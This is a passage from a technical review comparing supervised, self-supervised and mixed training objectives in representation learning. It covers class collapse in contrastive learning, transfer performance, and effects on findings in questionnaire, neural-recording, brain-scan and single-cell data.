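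A transformation that also skews the factors leaves Wz unchanged but makes the factors correlated, which contradicts a model that assumes they are independent. This becomes a real choice when there are several labels and the labels are themselves correlated, like age and blood pressure. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, pair each factor with one label and compare four constraints:

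- **Exclusive:** each factor correlates with its own label and with no other.
- **Independent:** the factors are uncorrelated with each other.
- **Intermediate:** a setting from 0 to 1 moves from the independent solution to the unconstrained one.
- **Unconstrained:** each factor follows its label as closely as possible.

They derive a formula for each solution and prove that the total correlation between factors and their own labels never decreases going down this list. Let M be the square root of the covariance matrix of the labels predicted by regression on the factors. If the factors must be independent, the correlation between factor p and its label is the diagonal entry M_pp. Without that constraint, it is the length of column p of M, which is at least M_pp. All four solutions are the same only when the predicted labels are uncorrelated with each other.

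Their formulas give the following values for two labels with a correlation of 0.6, if the factors contain all the information about both:

| Constraint | Correlation with own label | Correlation with other label | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Independent | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Intermediate (0.5) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

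Making the factors independent has little downside here, but each factor still tracks the other label a little, so it doesn't have a single meaning. Exclusive factors do have a single meaning, but they are the most weakly aligned and strongly correlated with each other. For categories that cover every case, such as a complete set of disease types, the exclusive solution doesn't exist, because the last category is determined by the others.

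Common scores for how cleanly factors separate can't establish which solution is best, because they rank solutions differently. In the simulations, scores based on predicting each label from all the factors together improved as the independence constraint loosened. A score based on the gap between the best and second-best single factors for predicting a label was higher when the factors were independent.

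Łazęcka and Szczurek also build the transformations into a probabilistic model, informed factor analysis, in which some factors each depend on one label and the rest are free. They fit the model once, transform the factors, and then let the decoder's weights adjust. They tested it on 150 breast-cancer patients, using measurements of gene activity, small regulatory RNAs and proteins, with three tumour subtypes as labels. As they loosened the independence constraint, the factors followed the subtypes more closely and became more correlated with each other. Individual factors explained a high share of the variation throughout, with the unconstrained factors explaining the most and the independent ones the least.

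They compared this with SOFA, an existing method that instead puts a weight on the label term in the loss. Even at its largest weight, SOFA's factors followed the subtypes less closely than theirs did near the unconstrained end. In simulations, a high weight made SOFA's factors more like copies of the labels. The breast-cancer data are a fairly easy case, though, because researchers originally defined these subtypes from gene activity, so the labels match a strong pattern in the inputs.

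No transformation can recover information that the representation has lost. Even the unconstrained factor can't correlate with its label more strongly than the best linear prediction from all the factors. If the factors didn't capture a weak signal, as in the mouse recordings, rotating them won't recover it, so the label has to influence training.

### Does the bias matter if only prediction matters?

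Tu and colleagues accept that it often doesn't matter if the factors describe the data poorly. When reconstruction is used only to regularise a classifier, as in the work of Le and colleagues, nobody uses the decoder after training. The biased models in the table were also among the most accurate.

*Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* goes further, arguing that a generative model that predicts poorly is not plausible. Its prediction-constrained training uses the encoder for predictions, so it allows the same kind of bias.

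Even so, the decoder mattered for prediction when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits and 49,900 unlabelled ones, prediction-constrained training alone reached 80% accuracy on new images. Adding a consistency rule raised accuracy to 92%. Under this rule, the predicted label must stay the same when the model rebuilds an image and encodes the copy, which trains the decoder to preserve whatever the label depends on. Accuracy rose to 97% with a decoder that could also shift, rotate and scale the images.

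The bias can also hurt prediction when the available inputs change. Electrodes fail, and different laboratories record from different brain regions. A new set of regions needs a new encoder, and without new labels that encoder can be trained only through the decoder. This is the same procedure as the refit test, so a model whose accuracy depends on a biased encoder would lose most of that accuracy. Tu and colleagues removed three of the 11 regions at random from each mouse and compared the two-encoder method with and without step 4, which changes the decoder. Step 4 raised accuracy from 75.1% to 77.3% with the neural network decoder and from 71.0% to 73.4% with the additive one. The gain is small, but prediction is the only goal in this task.

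## What does each objective discard, and can a mixture keep both?

Contrastive learning is well suited to comparing training with and without labels because the same formula works for both, so the two objectives differ only in which examples count as a match. To see what the encoder has discarded, researchers test the representation on distinctions that the training loss didn't cover, since contrastive models have no decoder to rebuild the input.

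### One formula, with and without labels

In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) give every representation a length of 1. For a representation u and its match v, the contrastive loss introduced earlier then becomes

ℓ(u, v) = −log [ exp(u·v/τ) / Σ exp(u·r/τ) ]

where u·v is the cosine similarity between u and v, and the sum runs over all the representations r in the batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. A lower τ, called the temperature, makes differences in similarity count more sharply. The two losses average ℓ over different pairs:

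- In the self-supervised contrastive loss, u and v come from the same image.
- In the supervised contrastive loss, u and v come from different images with the same label.

In the joint loss, Lee and colleagues put their weight α on the self-supervised part, so w = 1 − α.

### What labels alone discard

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, work out what each loss discards in an artificial set of images. Each image shows a dog or a cat, which is the label. The animal is either fluffy or not, which the labels don't record. The image also has one background feature, such as grass or forest, that is unrelated to the animal. The rest is random noise. An altered copy keeps the animal and the background but has new noise. The model is linear, and the loss is a variant that is easier to analyse, called the spectral contrastive loss:

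−2 × (average of u·v over matching pairs) + (average of (u·r)² over all pairs)

With labels, any two dogs count as a match. On the training images, this loss is lowest when all dogs have the same representation, so the model no longer distinguishes fluffy dogs from smooth ones, which is called class collapse. Xue and colleagues prove that class collapse on the training images need not extend to new images. If the images have far more dimensions than there are training examples, a model can respond strongly to fluffiness and use the noise in each training image to cancel that response. New images have different noise, so the response remains, and a linear probe can tell fluffy dogs from smooth ones almost perfectly.

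Cancelling fluffiness in this way takes large weights, because the noise is faint. Of all the models that reach the lowest possible loss, the one with the smallest weights doesn't respond to fluffiness at all, and a probe on its representation does no better than guessing. Collapse on new images therefore follows from the loss combined with a preference for simple models. Gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a loss in many small steps, tends towards simple solutions in other settings. Xue and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this tendency also causes class collapse.

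Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn fluffiness early in training, provided that fluffiness has a large enough average value across the images. In a simulation, the representation separated all four groups of animals after 45 passes through the data, and the groups within each class merged later. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, behaved similarly on CIFAR-100. They trained it with labels for 20 broad classes and then tested how well a probe could recognise the 100 narrower ones. Accuracy on the narrower classes rose for about 200 passes and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell. A few narrower classes had reached about 80% before the decline. Stopping early would have kept more of this detail, but accuracy on the broad classes would have been somewhat lower.

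### What inputs alone discard

Without labels, only copies of the same image match. Copies share class, fluffiness and background, so giving any one of these features a dimension in the representation lowers the loss by the same amount. If there are too few dimensions for all the features, many selections of them reach the same lowest loss, and some include the class. The size of the weights again determines which selection the model learns. A feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to fill a dimension, so the model with the smallest weights keeps the features with the largest variance, much as PCA does. If dog-versus-cat isn't among them, the model discards it, which is called feature suppression.

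A small example shows both failures. Suppose fluffiness has a variance of 1.00 across the images, grass-versus-forest 0.85, dog-versus-cat 0.64 and another background feature 0.50. One dimension of the representation always holds a constant. The table lists which features the model with the smallest weights keeps in the other dimensions, according to the theorems of Xue and colleagues.

| Dimensions | Inputs only (w = 0) | Labels only (w = 1) | Any mixture |
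|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fluffiness, grass or forest | dog or cat | dog or cat, fluffiness |
| 4 | fluffiness, grass or forest, dog or cat | dog or cat | dog or cat, fluffiness, grass or forest |

With three dimensions, the model trained on inputs alone learns nothing about the one distinction that the labels record. Adding a fourth dimension fixes this, but it doesn't help the model trained on labels alone.

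To test the role of capacity in real networks, Xue and colleagues added a channel containing a random number to each image. The number is useless for classification, but copies of an image share it, so it makes images easy to tell apart. They trained ResNet-18 without labels on CIFAR-10 images with this channel, and widened the network from 4 filters in its first block to 128. Accuracy at telling animals from vehicles rose from 86.7% to 97.7%, and accuracy on the ten original classes rose from 34.4% to 76.7%. Widening the whole network adds weights outside the representation too, but widening only the last block, by a factor of 16, still raised accuracy on the ten classes from 34.4% to 58.1%.

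Extra capacity doesn't always help. Xue and colleagues prove that a model of any size can discard the class if nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature and the alterations disturb the class more than that feature. An earlier study had found a practical case, in which photographic backgrounds crowd out the handwritten digits in front of them, especially when the copies keep their original colours, and adding dimensions doesn't help. The solution there is to alter the irrelevant feature, for example by changing the colours at random, so that it no longer identifies the image.

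### Why a mixture can keep both

The last column of the table follows from how much each feature counts in the joint loss. Dog-versus-cat is the same across copies of an image and across images with the same label, so it counts fully in both parts. Every other feature counts only in the self-supervised part, with weight 1 − w, so the class gets a dimension first. The other features count equally, so the model with the smallest weights fills the remaining dimensions in order of variance. Principal covariates regression behaved similarly just below w = 1.

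According to the theorem, this holds for any fixed label weight strictly between 0 and 1. But the mixture protects only the labelled feature. If grass-versus-forest had a variance of 1.10 instead of 0.85, a three-dimensional mixture would keep the background and lose the fluffiness.

Xue and colleagues also tested mixtures in real networks, using one label weight for each dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

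| Data | Tested on | Labels only | Inputs only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 narrow classes | 26.11 | – | 41.37 (w = 0.8) |
| MNIST with random numbers | 10 digits | – | 61.21 | 79.37 (w = 0.5) |
| CIFAR-100 with random numbers | 100 narrow classes | 28.13 | 34.11 | 35.72 (w = 0.8) |
| CIFAR-100 with random numbers | 20 broad classes | 61.10 | 52.32 | 63.94 (w = 0.8) |

The first two rows show large gains, but each compares the mixture only with the objective that fails on that dataset. On CIFAR-100, for example, training on inputs alone might also have beaten 26.11%. The last two rows compare the mixture with both objectives, and it beat the better one by 1.6 points on the narrow classes and 2.8 points on the broad ones. The mixture kept both kinds of information, but its advantage over the better single objective was small.

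### How much input weight prevents collapse

Lee and colleagues note that people rarely use the spectral loss in practice. They analysed the ordinary contrastive losses instead, with no assumptions about the data, and reached the stricter conclusion that a mixture can still collapse if its label weight is too high.

With labels only, the best arrangement of the representations puts all the images in a class at one point and the class points as far apart as possible. With inputs only, it puts every image equally far from every other image, whatever its class. For a mixture, the best arrangement lies on a path between these two. Every representation has length 1, so along this path the variance within classes and the variance between class centres add up to 1. More detail within classes therefore means less separation between them.

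To find where collapse begins, start with m classes that have each collapsed to a point, and spread the images of each class slightly. Spreading raises the supervised loss, because matching images move apart, and this costs an amount proportional to w. It also lowers the sum in the denominator of ℓ, which contains the similarities between images of the same class. In the collapsed state, a pair of images from the same class adds E times as much to that sum as a pair from different classes, where

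E = exp( m / ((m − 1)τ) )

With many images per class, the saving is proportional to (E − 1)/(E + m − 1). Spreading lowers the total loss when the saving is larger than the cost, so the classes keep some internal variation only if

w < (E − 1)/(E + m − 1)

or, equivalently, if the input weight is greater than m/(E + m − 1). For ten classes, this gives:

| Temperature τ | E | Input weight must exceed | Label weight must stay below |
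|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 67,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.804 | 0.196 |

At a temperature of 0.5, an even split between the two losses collapses each class to a single point. At 0.1, almost any mixture avoids collapse. A higher temperature makes the loss less sensitive to differences in similarity, so spreading out a class lowers the loss by less. For an even split, Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the temperature below about 1/log m for m classes, which is 0.43 for ten classes and 0.14 for a thousand.

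The theorem of Xue and colleagues has no such threshold because the spectral loss doesn't fix the length of the representations. Raising w there shrinks the distance between fluffy and smooth dogs, but a probe can rescale that distance unless it is zero, which happens only at w = 1.

When each class has only n images, the input weight must exceed

(mn − 1 + E) / (n(m − 1 + E))

which is always more than 1/n. The original supervised contrastive loss counts an image's own copy as one of n equal matches, so its input weight is effectively 1/n. That is just too little to prevent collapse.

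In practice, n is the number of images per class in a batch, because the loss compares only images from the same batch. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 or 200 images per class in each batch, and the variance they measured within classes closely followed the formula. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum input weight of about 0.1 for 10 images per class and 0.005 for 200, so small batches need more input weight. The proof assumes that the representation has about as many dimensions as there are images. This doesn't hold for real networks, but the predictions were still accurate in simulations with half the required dimensions.

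### Does collapse hurt transfer?

A representation *transfers* well if it is useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. To measure transfer, Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, on 100 classes of ImageNet at a temperature of 0.1. They then froze it and fitted linear probes on 11 other image datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several label weights.

| Label weight w | Variance within classes | Average of 11 datasets | Dog breeds | Food |
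|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (labels only) | 0.014 | 68.00 | 62.04 | 57.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.021 | 68.16 | 62.10 | 59.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 | 62.78 | 60.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 68.36 | 60.73 | 62.72 |
| 0 (inputs only) | 0.830 | 63.06 | 46.19 | 62.02 |

An even split gave the best average, but it was only 1.06 points better than labels alone. Lee and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how reliable this difference is. Dropping the labels entirely lowered the average by much more, 6 points. The effect also varied by dataset. Compared with labels alone, training on inputs alone scored 16 points lower on dog breeds but 4 points higher on food.

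The same networks showed even smaller gains on other tasks. In object detection, labels alone scored 53.21, the even split 53.09, and the best mixture (w = 0.8) 53.27. The even split beat labels alone by 0.35 points when the probe had one labelled example per class, and by 0.51 points when it had five.

Collapse may have done so little damage because it happened at the output of the projector, a small network that sits between the encoder and the loss during training. Lee and colleagues measured the variance there, but they removed the projector before testing transfer. The encoder can keep differences that the projector discards.

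The batches may also explain why the variance rose so slowly as the label weight fell. A batch of 256 images from 100 classes holds 2.56 images per class on average, and putting that number into the formula for n gives a minimum input weight of about 0.39. The measured variance barely changed between input weights of 0 and 0.2 but was clearly higher by 0.4. The match is only approximate, because the theorem assumes that every class has the same number of images in each batch.

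The formula is less accurate at w = 0. It predicts that images of the same class will be no closer together than any others, which would give a variance within classes of almost 1. The measured value was 0.83, and a probe could still recognise many classes. Lee (2025) offers an explanation in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*. The derivation starts from a supervised objective that moves each image towards the average representation of its class and away from the nearest other class. Without labels, the average over an image's altered copies can stand in for the class average, and the result closely resembles the usual self-supervised loss. The trained model tends to be more accurate when the alterations bring this substitute closer to the real class average, so the choice of alterations provides some of the information that labels would. *Self-Supervised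 Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that the self-supervised loss approximates a supervised one that never pushes images of the same class apart, and that the minimum of this supervised loss has collapsed classes.

### Ordinary classifiers lose detail too

Most supervised models are classifiers trained without a contrastive loss, and their classes contract as well. Near the end of training, the images of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out at equal distances from each other. Vardan Papyan and colleagues named this pattern *neural collapse* in 2020. The supervised contrastive loss produces the same arrangement at its minimum.

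Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine ways of training a classifier on ImageNet, using eight copies of ResNet-50 for each. All nine use only labels (w = 1), so any differences come from the form of the label loss. The researchers measured how tightly each class clusters as one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so a value of 1 means each class has collapsed to a single point. The table shows five of the nine, with accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for linear probes on new datasets.

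| Label loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Of the nine losses, softmax cross-entropy, the standard one, gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the best transfer on most of the new datasets. The rank correlation between class separation and transfer was −0.93. Because the losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature of one of them, cosine softmax. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.24 to 0.77, and accuracy on car models fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy stopped improving at about 0.04, so the extra separation beyond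 that point hurt transfer without improving classification. A higher temperature made the classes tighter here, as it does in the theorem of Lee and colleagues.

These large drops in accuracy occur only when the representation is frozen. When Kornblith and colleagues finetuned the whole network on each new dataset, all nine loss functions gave an average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4%. This may be because the loss functions produced similar representations in all but the last few layers, which finetuning changes the most.

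Tight classes are also useful when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Kornblith and colleagues fitted new ImageNet classifiers to 40,000 images that the networks hadn't seen, and the most separated representations did better than those from softmax cross-entropy. Of the 37 pet breeds in the table, 25 are also ImageNet classes, which probably explains why accuracy on the pet task fell so little.

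Collapse also makes it easier to detect unfamiliar inputs, because when the known classes form tight clusters, an image from an unknown class is more likely to land in the empty space between them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. In their design, a projector with fixed weights produces tight clusters for detection, while an extra loss keeps the encoder's representations spread out for transfer. This loss grows as a representation gets closer to its nearest neighbour. It doesn't use labels, so it is an unsupervised objective. Its weight is 0.05 against 1 for the classifier, which gives a label weight of 0.95.

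In their VGG17 network, an older convolutional design, the encoder was better for classifying images from new datasets and the projector was better for detecting unfamiliar images. Probes misclassified 42% of images from the new datasets when trained on the encoder and 66% when trained on the projector. When the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 88% of unfamiliar ones using the encoder and 65% using the projector. A single representation would have had to compromise between these tasks.

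The benefit for transfer depended on the network. Compared with ordinary training, the new design cut the error on new datasets from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17, but only from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet-18. It made almost no difference for a small vision transformer (52.7% and 52.6%). The extra loss doesn't explain all of the improvement in VGG17. Harun and colleagues also changed how the network rescales its activations between layers, and without that change the error was 52.0%, no better than ordinary training.

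### Supervised and self-supervised vision models

Much larger models show a similar division. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model trained without labels or captions. Its main objective, a relative of contrastive matching, trains the network to agree with a slowly updated copy of itself about different views of an image. The paper compares this model with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learn to match images with their captions, a looser form of label. The table gives results for models with about 300 million weights, and higher scores are better.

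| Model | Training signal | ImageNet | Objects in unusual settings | Outlining objects | Finding the same landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 90.2 | 74.8 | 54.9 | 63.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 90.1 | 75.0 | 43.6 | 21.4 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 90.1 | 74.9 | 39.7 | 25.6 |

All three models recognise objects equally well, but the caption-trained ones are much worse at outlining objects and at finding other photographs of the same building. Captions usually name what an image shows without describing where each part is or which building it is, so the caption loss probably doesn't preserve those details. The models also differ in their training images and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The DINOv3 model in the table learned from a teacher with nearly 7 billion weights, and its training images included ImageNet, without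 the labels.

Training on inputs alone also discarded detail. In large models, long training improved the description of the whole image but gradually worsened the description of its regions. Siméoni and colleagues added a training phase to repair this. Earlier self-supervised models lacked that phase and had to trade the quality of one description for the other.

Labels appear to sharpen distinctions that a self-supervised model already makes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared DINOv2, a self-supervised model, with a supervised model of the same design. The researchers counted the dimensions that could each separate a broad group of ImageNet classes from the rest with an AUC above 0.70. For primates, DINOv2 had 30 such dimensions and the supervised model had 107. For dogs, DINOv2 had none and the supervised model had 8. Both models had some such dimensions for most groups. The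 supervised model had trained on these classes, so the test favours it.

For images far from ImageNet, pretraining on ImageNet labels can be a worse starting point than no pretraining at all. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) finetuned networks to recognise abnormal development in fish embryos, using 5% of the available labels. A network pretrained on ImageNet without labels reached 58.8% accuracy, one with no pretraining reached 45.7%, and one pretrained on ImageNet labels reached only 27.1%. The last figure includes two runs out of five that failed to converge, so it reflects unstable finetuning as well as lost information. Self-supervised training was far more useful on unlabelled embryo images than on ImageNet, with linear probe accuracies of 86.4% and 53.9% respectively.

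Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, combined eight self-supervised methods with a label loss at equal weights (w = 0.5) and compared this joint training with staged training on 11 datasets covering many kinds of image. Neither approach was best on every dataset. Joint training was faster and did well when labels were scarce, while staged training was more reliable on several specialised datasets and with contrastive methods. Das and colleagues had also found that a contrastive loss conflicted with an ordinary classification loss. The mixtures of Xue and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues avoid part of that conflict by using the same contrastive formula for both objectives.

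The comparison by Munia and colleagues partly favours joint training, because joint training let the labels change the whole network, while in the staged version they froze the encoder for classification and fitted only a linear layer to the labels. Some of the advantage of joint training may therefore come from adapting the encoder to the labels, which finetuning would also have done.

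## How does the choice of objective change what is found in scientific data?

The image experiments in the last section had known classes, so researchers could measure what each objective lost. Scientists looking for unknown groups or brain patterns have no known answers to check against. When two objectives lead to different findings on the same data, either the data contain both patterns or one pattern is an artifact of its objective. This problem has come up in studies of children's behaviour, brain activity and single cells, and the quality of their checks varies widely.

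### Questionnaires about children and their teachers

The questionnaire study by Cao and colleagues, discussed earlier, had 757 matched pairs of records. Each pair combined a teacher's 139 answers about their own wellbeing, burnout and confidence with that teacher's 82 ratings of a child's behaviour. The four groups found with PCA had 339, 217, 117 and 97 children.

The table compares PCA, the contrastive model that matched teachers to children, and the version of that model that also predicted behaviour scores. Silhouette measures how separate the groups are and can't exceed 1. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and is about 1 when the groups don't differ. Each column uses the groups found in that model's representation.

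| Measure | PCA | Matching | Matching and behaviour prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct child among the ten nearest | 1.98% | 56.14% | 4.36% |
| Silhouette | – | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| F, behavioural difficulties | 161.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| F, social behaviour | 682.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| F, classroom behaviour | 834.1 | 4.5 | 16.9 |

Adding behaviour prediction made the groups much more separate, but the new groups hardly differ in behaviour. Their average social scores range from 60.3 to 63.0, while those of the PCA groups range from 46.3 to 67.5. A linear probe for the difficulties score had an R² of −0.045 after matching alone and −0.009 after joint training. A negative R² means the probe did worse than guessing the average for every child. These are poor results, because the difficulties score summarises ratings that the encoder received as input.

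Cao and colleagues conclude that the two objectives compete for capacity. But they report no loss weight, and their training figures suggest the losses were badly unbalanced. The matching loss started at about 29.7 when trained alone, and the joint loss started at about 5,061. If the matching loss started at a similar value in joint training, behaviour prediction made up over 99% of the initial joint loss. The fall in matching from 56% to 4% could then come from the units of the behaviour scores. Finding out whether a better compromise exists would require testing a range of weights.

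The 757 pairs in the matching result involve only 96 teachers, so each teacher's answers appear in about eight pairs on average. The model represents a teacher the same way in each of those pairs, so it ranks the children in the same order every time. Only one child can come first, so at most 96 of the 757 pairs (12.7%) can count as a correct first choice. The model got 55 (7.27%), which means that for 55 of the 96 teachers, the top-ranked child was one of their own. The model was recognising whose class a child belonged to, and the top ten places can hold most of a class.

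Several things could reveal which class a child is in, including how harshly the teacher rates. The four behaviour groups are unlikely to be one of them. When Cao and colleagues tried to predict the most common group in a class from the teacher's answers, they were right 60.5% of the time, while always naming the most frequent group would have been right 63.5% of the time.

The model may also have memorised the pairs. Cao and colleagues trained on the 757 pairs and ranked the same 757 children, and they describe no held-out pairs. Their confidence interval (51.8% to 56.5%) comes from resampling those pairs, so it doesn't measure how the model would do on new ones. A fair test would leave out whole teachers, because if only random pairs were left out, the model would have seen the same teachers with other children.

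In *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition*, Huang, Srivastava and Wang (2026) explain why matching can't be expected to find behaviour. They model two linked sources and a target, and divide the variation into three kinds, treating the rest as noise: shared by the sources and predictive of the target, predictive but present in only one source, and shared but irrelevant. Without the target, a model can't separate the shared variation that is predictive from the shared variation that is irrelevant. A matching loss couldn't distinguish a teacher's rating habits from a child's real difficulties if both affected the two questionnaires. Information found only in the child's ratings doesn't help with matching at all.

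### Matching moments by time or by behaviour

In brain recordings, the two objectives sometimes agree. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) introduced CEBRA, a contrastive method in which the user chooses which moments of a recording count as a match, so no altered copies are needed. In the time setting, matches are moments close together in time, and labels play no part (w = 0). In the behaviour setting, matches are moments when the animal was doing something similar (w = 1). A hybrid setting divides the representation into parts instead of weighting two losses. In one example, behaviour and time together shaped three dimensions, and time alone shaped two more.

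The main test used recordings from four rats that ran back and forth on a 1.6-metre track for water. Each recording covered 48 to 120 neurons in the hippocampus, a region known to represent place, and was divided into 25-millisecond windows. When Schneider and colleagues trained on the rat's position and direction, the representation formed a smooth loop that followed the track out and back. Training on time alone produced much the same loop. A topological analysis, which counts separate pieces, loops and hollows, gave one piece and one loop for both.

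The agreement probably arises because a rat running at 40 centimetres a second covers one centimetre in 25 milliseconds, so moments that are close in time are also close in position. Time can then stand in for the label. This wouldn't work for a behaviour that changes abruptly or that only a few neurons encode. The agreement also depends on the method. Schneider and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder that can take behaviour labels, and its representations with and without labels looked quite different.

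Schneider and colleagues suggest choosing between hypotheses by comparing CEBRA's final loss for different labels, and position with direction gave the lowest. But the lowest loss CEBRA can reach depends on how specific the matches are. If matches share a yes/no label and both answers are equally common, the loss can fall at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, below its value for an uninformative representation. With ten equally common labels, it can fall up to 2.3 nats. A detailed label can therefore reach a lower loss than a coarse one even if the neurons follow both perfectly. It is safer to compare each label with a shuffled version of itself, as they also did.

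Training with one label can bring out a difference that the label doesn't record. Schneider and colleagues used recordings from a monkey's somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and limb position. The monkey either reached in one of eight directions or had its arm bumped in one of them. They trained a model on the recordings with hand position as the only label. In the learned representation, active reaches traced paths with a clear start and stop, bumps traced continuous paths, and a nearest-neighbour classifier could tell the two apart. However, the hand may move differently in a reach and a bump, so the position label could explain part of the difference.

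*BRAID* (2025) points out that CEBRA has no decoder for predicting behaviour or neural activity from its representation, so users have to fit one afterwards. The refit test from two sections ago compares an encoder with its decoder, so it can't be applied to CEBRA.

### Learning the behaviour first

Neural activity tied to a particular behaviour often accounts for a minority of the variation in a recording. Omid Sani, Hamidreza Abbaspourazad and colleagues designed preferential subspace identification (PSID) for this situation. *Identifying behavioral links to neural dynamics of multifiber photometry recordings*, which applies the method to mice, writes the model as

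x(t+1) = A x(t) + noise

y(t) = C_y x(t) + noise

z(t) = C_z x(t) + noise

Here y is the neural activity, z is the behaviour, and x is a hidden state that changes over time. The state has two parts, x₁ for activity related to the behaviour and x₂ for the rest. PSID finds x₁ by regressing future behaviour on past neural activity.

The method in effect sets w = 1 for the first part of the representation and w = 0 for the second. The researcher doesn't have to choose a loss weight, but still has to choose how many dimensions each part gets. In the earlier example with two uncorrelated inputs and a label equal to the weaker one, learning in this order puts the weaker input in the first factor and the stronger one in the second, regardless of their units.

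In the original experiment, two monkeys made three-dimensional reaching and grasping movements. The abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Isolate and Decode Brain Signal Patterns for Specific Behaviors* reports that the behaviour-related activity had significantly fewer dimensions than models trained without behaviour implied. PSID also found rotating patterns of activity that predicted the movements better. An unsupervised model may therefore make movement-related activity look more complex than it is, because the model's dimensions also capture other processes.

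Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi (2024), in *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics*, extended the idea to neural networks. Their method, DPAD, trains one section of a recurrent network to predict behaviour, then a second section to predict the neural activity that the first leaves unexplained. They compared it with a similar network trained only to predict neural activity, using data from four monkeys that each performed a different movement task. DPAD predicted behaviour more accurately on held-out data. It also predicted neural activity at least as well, because the second section could model what the first had left out.

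Sani and colleagues argue that a single mixed loss may blend behaviour-related and other activity in the same factors. The rotating factor in the linear example did this, blending the two inputs at most weights. But separating the two kinds of activity also requires assumptions. "Relevant" means relevant to the measured behaviour, so activity behind an unmeasured behaviour ends up in the second part. *BAND*, a study of how monkeys correct a disturbed reach, adds that PSID assumes any time lag between the relevant part and the neural activity is constant.

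### Object categories in brain scans

An extra objective should help most when there are few examples with many measurements each, as in brain scans. Orouji, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2025), in *Task relevant autoencoding enhances machine learning for human neuroscience*, used scans of 59 people. Each person saw 3,600 images, 90 from each of 40 categories of animals and objects, while a scanner measured about 2,400 points in a part of the visual system that responds to objects. They added a category classifier to a small autoencoder and called the model TRACE. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a label multiplier times the classification error. They used the same settings for the scans as for two sets of ordinary images, and trained a separate model for each person.

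The measure of category separation compares distances between images of different categories with distances between images of the same category, in standard deviations. The table gives the average over the 59 people with 30-dimensional representations.

| Model | Separation in the representation | Separation in the rebuilt scans |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.09 |
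| Variational autoencoder | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Adding labels tripled the separation in the representation, and the rebuilt scans were nearly as close to the originals as the plain autoencoder's. Above 60 dimensions, a classifier trained on TRACE's rebuilt scans did better than one trained on the original scans.

Orouji and colleagues describe the rebuilt scans as cleaner and hope to use them in neurofeedback, in which people learn to produce a target pattern of brain activity. A cleaner pattern suits that purpose because the target is a typical response to a category. It would be much less useful for studying how responses to two different dogs differ, because a decoder that receives mostly label information tends to return the average of a class, as Rathjens and Wiskott's experiments showed.

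One of Orouji and colleagues' comparisons overstates the gain. An earlier study had told one category from all the rest with 71.7% accuracy, and they give 94.4% as the equivalent figure for TRACE. They counted a prediction as correct if the true category was among the model's top 20 of 40, which is easier than it sounds. If a model ranked the true category above any given alternative 71.7% of the time, independently for each alternative, the true category would be in the top 20 more than 99% of the time. Real rankings aren't independent, so the figure would be lower, but the two percentages are on different scales.

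### Cell types and finer cell states

Single-cell data describe each cell by the activity of its genes or by its proteins. Researchers often know a cell's broad type and want to find finer states within that type, such as whether the cell is dividing. Training only to reconstruct the data does not fully determine how the cells are arranged in the representation. *scHNTL* notes that a decoder can undo any reversible change to the representation, just as the linear decoders described earlier could.

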